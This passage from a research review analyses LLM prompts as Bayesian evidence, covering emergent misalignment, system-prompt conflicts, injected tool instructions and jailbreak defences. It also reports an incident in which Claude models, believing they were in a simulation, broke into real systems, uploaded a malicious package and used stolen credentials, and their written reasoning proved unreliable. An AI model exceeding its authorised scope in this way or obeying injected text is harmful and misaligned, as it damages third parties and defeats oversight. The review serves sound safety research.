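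These results show that the position along the axis affects behaviour, but about 40% of the harmful responses remained, so some of the behaviour must depend on something else. If the position reflects the log odds on the Assistant, capping has an advantage over adding a fixed steering vector, because enough evidence can outweigh a constant shift but cannot push the position below the minimum that capping sets. Capping does not reveal why a model drifted, because it would raise a low position in the same way whether the cause was inference about the persona, fading attention or a habit of agreeing.

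### Opinions that change with debate and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on a set of questions, gave them a task and then asked again. In some tasks, another model debated with the model or tried to persuade it, over up to ten rounds. In others, the model read long political texts or researched a subject online. The table shows how often stated positions changed, in percent.

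| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 10.8 |

A model can change its position after a debate without changing its persona. It may have been persuaded by a good argument, or it may be agreeing to please its partner. The conversation and reading columns are not directly comparable, because Geng and colleagues used moral and safety questions for the conversations and political questions for the reading. The smaller numbers for reading, which involves no partner to please, therefore don't show how much agreement contributes.

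The reading results fit persona inference best. Models generally moved towards the politics of what they had read. In one test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, and masking the 200 sentences most relevant to each question left that figure unchanged. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information about the question. But those 200 sentences alone also changed Grok's position in 90% of cases, so either part of the text was enough to produce the same effect.

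Both results would make sense if the model were inferring an author from the text. Any substantial part of a political book reveals its author's outlook, which predicts opinions on subjects the book never mentions. Fading attention explains the results poorly, because the model's original positions came from training, not from earlier text in the prompt. However, the model might be picking up the book's tone and vocabulary without representing an author.

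When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 faced longer attempts at persuasion, their stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their choices of action kept changing. If a single posterior drove both positions and actions, the two should change together, unless the actions require stronger evidence.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain it as persona inference, since a character who secretly inserts security flaws is probably malicious in other ways. They point out that the effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Suppose that, without being asked, a malicious assistant inserts a flaw 50% of the time and a helpful one 1% of the time. Each flaw then multiplies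 the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for the flaw and both assistants would provide it 90% of the time, the flaw leaves the odds unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to examples in a prompt. A series of bad medical answers should raise the probability of a malicious persona, which makes bad answers on other subjects more likely. But it should also raise the probability of a narrow persona that is bad only at medicine. If both personas are equally likely to produce the examples, adding more won't change the odds between them. Suppose the malicious persona has four times the prior of the narrow one. Its probability would then approach 80% as examples accumulate. A few good answers on other subjects would favour the narrow persona and reduce the broad misbehaviour, even if the bad medical answers stayed in the prompt.

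Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation of misalignment caused by fine-tuning. They trained six models on sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, and tested them on 822 varied prompts. Before training, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training examples in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to the training examples drew more harmful responses after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no such pattern when they instead prompted models to adopt an evil persona. Rewriting the training examples in a different format, from advice to code or the reverse, reduced the misbehaviour by about half on average.

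The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li, Dai and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between prompts. Still, a model that had simply become malicious should not misbehave so much less on prompts unlike its training examples. Their account may also explain why the broad effect is prevented when the training prompts ask for insecure code, since the request makes those prompts less like ordinary ones. A Bayesian could reply that the model inferred a narrower persona, such as someone who gives bad advice to people who ask for it, but would need to specify that persona before seeing the results.

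The contrast between fine-tuning and persona prompts suggests a way to test how in-context examples work. Researchers could put bad medical answers in the prompt and measure harmful responses to the same 822 questions. If harmful responses became less common as the questions moved further from medicine, the examples would be working as fine-tuning does. If they were about equally common at every distance, as with the evil persona prompt, that would favour the explanation that the model infers a persona from the examples.

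## How reliable instructions and examples are as means of control

A developer who writes a system prompt usually wants it to hold for the whole conversation, whatever the user or a web page adds later. If a model updates on its prompt by Bayes' rule, no single instruction can guarantee that. Suppose an assistant with no system prompt declines to give medical advice in one conversation out of a hundred. The developer adds "Do not give medical advice", a sentence 10,000 times as likely in conversations where the assistant declines as in those where it doesn't. The odds that the assistant declines rise from 1 to 99 to about 101 to 1. The user then pastes in exchanges in which an assistant gives medical advice anyway. If each is ten times as likely in conversations where the assistant doesn't decline, two of them bring the odds back to about even.

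| Contrary exchanges | Odds on declining | Probability of declining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 4 | 1 to 99 | 1% |

The calculation yields four predictions:

- A prompt selects among behaviours the model already represents, because multiplying a prior of zero leaves it at zero.
- Less probable behaviours need more evidence. With a prior of one in a million, the same instruction would raise the probability of declining only to 1%.
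- An instruction has a fixed weight, so enough later text can cancel it.
- Change can be sudden. The first contrary exchange lowers the probability by 8 percentage points and the second by 41.

### What a system prompt changes

If a safety prompt only selects among existing behaviours, it should make a model refuse more often without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. From the share of unsafe requests a model refuses (H) and the share of safe requests it refuses (F), they calculated

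$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the requests better, and a lower c means that it is readier to refuse anything.

Both d′ and c have a direct Bayesian meaning. Suppose the model represents each request as a number x, normally distributed with unit variance around d′/2 for unsafe requests and −d′/2 for safe ones. The log-likelihood ratio is then d′x. If b is the log odds in favor of refusing before the request arrives, the model refuses when b + d′x is positive, so the threshold on x is c = −b/d′. A prompt that changed only the prior would therefore change c but not d′.

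This is roughly what happened in 13 models. Average c fell from 0.55 under prompts that put answering first to 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first, and it fell in every model. Average d′ stayed between about 2.25 and 2.46 across the kinds of prompt. Clearer instructions also lowered c without reliably changing d′. With d′ at 2.4, switching from answering-first to refusing-first prompts is equivalent to multiplying the prior odds by about 1.8. The switch would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%.

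The result supports the first prediction, but any general reluctance to answer would produce it too. The method also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, and the three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each.

Prompts also made other behaviours more common without making them consistent. The model asked for clarification in 47% of responses when prompted to, up from 32%. It treated quoted text as untrusted in only 0.23% of responses before it was prompted to do so. Prompting multiplied the odds by about four, but the share stayed below 1%. The low starting rate makes this result consistent with the second prediction, although many of the test requests gave the model no untrusted text to isolate.

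### System prompts in conflict with later text

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put conflicting instructions in the system prompt and the user's message, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain text. When nothing opposed an instruction, all eight models followed it more than 94% of the time. In conflicts, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. A developer who tests an instruction unopposed therefore learns very little about how well it will hold in a conflict, because odds of 20 to 1 and 20,000 to 1 both produce almost perfect compliance when nothing opposes the instruction.

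When a user's message conflicts with the system prompt, a model might follow the user's message only because it comes later. To check this, the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message and measured how often the model followed the first one. Moving that instruction into the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B, lowered it by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and made almost no difference in Gemma 3 27B, whose template places system text in the user's turn. A model can therefore give the same words in the same order more or less weight depending on their source. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, but predicting the direction of the effect would have required knowledge of each model's post-training.

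Adding a vector to Llama's activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts, so the model had not lost the ability to obey. This fits the idea of selection among existing behaviours. However, the vector that best separated the two outcomes had little effect, so again a signal that could be read from the model's activations was not necessarily one that affected its behaviour.

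In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user over instructions hidden in a tool's output in 69.6%. On a matched set of direct requests to break a rule in the system prompt, stricter wording, including an order to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. The stricter wording multiplied the odds of compliance by about 27 in GLM 5 and 5 in Qwen 3 235B, but did not change them in Grok 4.20. The added clauses therefore did not act like evidence of a fixed strength, which would multiply the odds by a similar factor in every model, and a developer cannot assume that a phrase tested in one model will have the same effect in another.

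The tool tests also bear on the second prediction. Models resisted hidden instructions to close other customers' support tickets 94% of the time, but resisted hidden instructions to change the language of the reply only 46% of the time. A Bayesian would say that unauthorised actions had a lower prior, so the same sort of text was not enough to produce them. Separate training against harmful tool use would also explain the gap, and in the Bayesian account such training is one way to lower the prior.

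### Three examples added to a safety prompt

Examples moved coin forecasts further than a stated bias did. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few examples, including examples of refusals, also strengthen a safety instruction. They used small models and 520 harmful requests combined with six jailbreak techniques. One system prompt assigned a role, beginning "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant". Another described a task, beginning "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses". Both included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. The researchers then added three examples, either of harmless questions and answers or of refusals. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

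| Model | Role | Role + harmless | Role + refusals | Task | Task + harmless | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

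In Wang and colleagues' study, examples lowered safety more under the task prompt than under the role prompt, but on average they did not help under the role prompt. The study concludes that examples have opposite effects, raising safety by about 2 points under the role prompt and lowering it by 6.6 to 8.7 under the task prompt. However, the role-prompt average leaves out the reasoning model, which the task-prompt average includes. Over the same five models, harmless examples changed safety by +0.1 points under the role prompt and −6.6 under the task prompt, and refusal examples changed it by −0.9 and −8.7. Across all four of the study's datasets, the average changes were −0.6 and −0.9 under the role prompt and −3.0 and −4.0 under the task prompt, with standard deviations of 3 to 8 points.

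The paper derives the role result from Bayes' rule. A role prompt favours concepts in which the model is a safe assistant, and safe examples are more likely under those concepts, so the examples should raise the concepts' posterior probability. This argument applies equally to the task prompt, because a refusal is evidence of a safe assistant whichever prompt precedes it. For the task prompt, though, the paper argues that added text leaves less attention for the instruction. That would weaken the role prompt too, since both prompts come at the beginning. Neither mechanism predicts a difference between the two prompts unless it is applied to only one of them.

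Some details fit neither mechanism. Harmless facts about France should be about equally likely from a safe and an unsafe assistant, yet they helped Pangu's role prompt slightly more than refusals did. In Qwen 7B, the three refusals multiplied the odds of a safe response by about six under the role prompt and divided them by almost six under the task prompt. The paper attributes the refusals' greater average damage to their length, but the only refusal it prints is slightly shorter than the harmless example.

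The Bayesian derivation therefore does not explain the result. The experiment also used only one wording of each prompt, so the difference may come from the wording rather than from roles and tasks. A proper test would use several wordings of each and vary the number of examples, which stayed at three throughout. The derivation predicts that refusals will add steadily to the log odds and that harmless examples will add almost nothing.

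### Sensitivity to wording and length

Small differences in evidence matter most when the odds are nearly even. One extra nat of evidence can raise a probability from 38% to 62%, but raises 99% only to 99.6%. If two phrasings of an instruction provide slightly different amounts of evidence, the choice between them should affect the model's output a great deal when the odds are close and hardly at all otherwise.

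The effect of rewording a prompt on accuracy varies widely between studies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work from 2024 in which accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning, and by 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B. Ordinary instruction tuning raised average performance but left most of the sensitivity in place. In *KairosAgent* (2026), by contrast, rewording the tool-use policy in the system prompt changed a forecasting system's accuracy by no more than 1.95 points. To test the Bayesian explanation, researchers would have to check whether the large gaps occur on questions where the model was close to evenly split between answers. Simple advice about which part of a prompt to word most carefully is unlikely to hold across models. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that, in two model families, larger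 models were more sensitive to changes in the first half of a prompt and smaller ones to changes in the second half.

The Bayesian account has more trouble explaining why a longer context weakens instructions, because neutral text should not change the odds. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve evidence or beliefs. If a model spreads its attention evenly, the prompt's share shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the context. A system prompt of 200 tokens gets 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. Real attention is not even, but the explanation fits the earlier finding that passages from old books weakened safety instructions. It would also fit the loss of persona instructions that *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found in dialogues well within the models' context windows.

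The developer's remedy depends on the cause. If contrary evidence has outweighed an instruction, the remedy is to remove or counter that evidence. If the instruction's influence has merely faded, repeating it or shortening the context should be enough.

### Training that ranks instructions by source

Developers increasingly train models to settle conflicts by asking where an instruction came from. OpenAI's order is system, developer, user, tool. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of the set of replies that remain acceptable. Start with all possible replies and take the sources in order of rank. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of source i, then

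$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply belongs to both sets}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A user's request for French narrows the set if the system prompt doesn't specify a language, and has no effect if the system prompt requires English. Under this rule, even a thousand user messages cannot override one system message. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, the weights of all the messages add up, so enough user messages could outweigh it.

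A Bayesian model could still come close to the rule if training changed what each message is evidence for. In ordinary text, "Forget the rule about medical advice" often comes before medical advice, so it raises the odds that advice will follow. But if the assistant in training follows its system prompt however often users ask it not to, the sentence is evidence only of what the user wants, not of what the assistant will do, and the odds on declining stay at 101 to 1. Such training changes the weight of later text, as Ackerman and Panickssery's training did for bad examples, instead of only lowering a prior.

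Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, teach models this distinction between instructions and data with deliberately artificial pairs of instructions. In one pair, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The model should treat the user's instruction as data and return it, unaltered, inside the tags. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary use, where the rest of the context determines whether an email returned by a tool counts as information or as an order.

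After training on 9,544 such pairs, Qwen3.5 9B kept 34 percentage points more of its normal performance when instructions conflicted, and Gemma 4 12B kept 19 points more. The tests used realistic tasks that were not in the training, so the models had learned more than how to respond to tags. Chen and colleagues did not test attacks designed against the trained models. In a few cases a model did better with conflicting instructions than without them, which they think indicates excessive caution.

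Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against a second model that repeatedly revised its messages to make GPT-5 Mini break a rule, and a short program checked each reply. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. A model can pass many such tests by refusing everything that looks suspicious, so the researchers added harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones. The model handled 79% of these correctly before training and all of them afterward. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

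Adaptive attackers still succeeded about one time in eight, so the trained model follows the ranking only approximately. Repeating the conflicting request would show what kind of protection the training provides. If the model gives each repetition no weight, the attackers' success rate should stay flat as requests accumulate, but if training has only raised the rule's starting odds, the rate should eventually rise.

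### When a model discounts evidence against its prompt

A model can also rely too heavily on what its prompt says. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The operators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

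When researchers showed the outputs from that run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Part of the gap arises because nobody asked the model for a judgement during the run. A Bayesian could explain much of the rest by a strong prior that the run was a simulation, because an elaborate simulation would also produce realistic outputs.

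Enough evidence should still overturn such a prior. If the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation and each output is 1% more likely on the real internet, about 930 independent outputs would make the odds even. The run contained nearly 1,900 actions, though their outputs were not independent, since one perfect replica of the internet would explain them all. But the model's stated view moved further toward a simulation. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged this up to 88% of the time soon after it had decided on the upload, and about 15% of the time by action 250. A Bayesian should not, on average, become more certain that the internet is simulated by reading its own assertions that it is.

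Its actions did not follow its stated beliefs either. Researchers edited the transcript to include stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the upload. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%, but the rate of actions outside the test stayed near 45%. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of the reruns the model looked for a simulated alternative. This looks like the sudden change that the fourth prediction describes, but it could equally mean that the model obeys plain statements and ignores what it would have to infer.

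The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last, and in 55%, 45% and 40% when one, two or three of its own turns followed. Later text can therefore outweigh an instruction. The decline was steep at first and then slow, whereas if each turn carried equal evidence against the reminder, the drop from 90% to 55% would imply about 14% after two turns and 2% after three. The slowing could come from averaging over points in the run where the model was more or less ready to stop, or from a preference for the most recent text.

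One such case shows that a model can hold to the premise of its prompt despite a great deal of contrary evidence, but not how often this happens. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the fourth in a set that this scan had missed. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other case of similar severity, but it started from signs of internet access, so it would have missed models that held to a false premise without going online. The case also doesn't separate the effect of the premise from the effect of having an unfinished task. An internal research model in another of the incidents always abandoned its task within four turns of losing its target if the instructions allowed it to stop without penalty, which suggests that the task mattered too. Repeating the whole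 run without any claim about a simulation would help separate the two effects.

The models' written reasoning was also unreliable. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic took the models' statements that they were in a simulation largely at face value. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

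### What to measure before relying on a prompt

A developer doesn't need to settle whether a model is Bayesian to find out how far a prompt will hold. These measurements would help:

1. **Selectivity.** Run the same requests with and without the prompt, and include requests for which the desired behaviour would be wrong. A safety prompt tested only on harmful requests can look excellent when it has merely made the model refuse more of everything.
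2. **Resistance to conflict.** Oppose the prompt with instructions from the user and from a tool. Then put both instructions in the user's message, to see what the system prompt's position adds.
3. **The transition point.** Add contrary examples or turns one at a time until the behaviour changes, and record the number for each conversation as well as the average. Repeat the test with neutral text of the same length to separate contrary evidence from fading.
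4. **Wording.** Try at least ten versions of the prompt, with and without any examples that will accompany it, and look at the worst result.
5. **Response to a false premise.** If the prompt describes the model's surroundings, supply evidence that the description is wrong. Record what the model does as well as what it says it believes.

The number of tests limits how reliable we can show a prompt to be. If a prompt never fails in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 10,000 failures a day in a service with a million similar conversations daily. The rate could be higher when people are trying to break the prompt, because they don't choose their messages at random.
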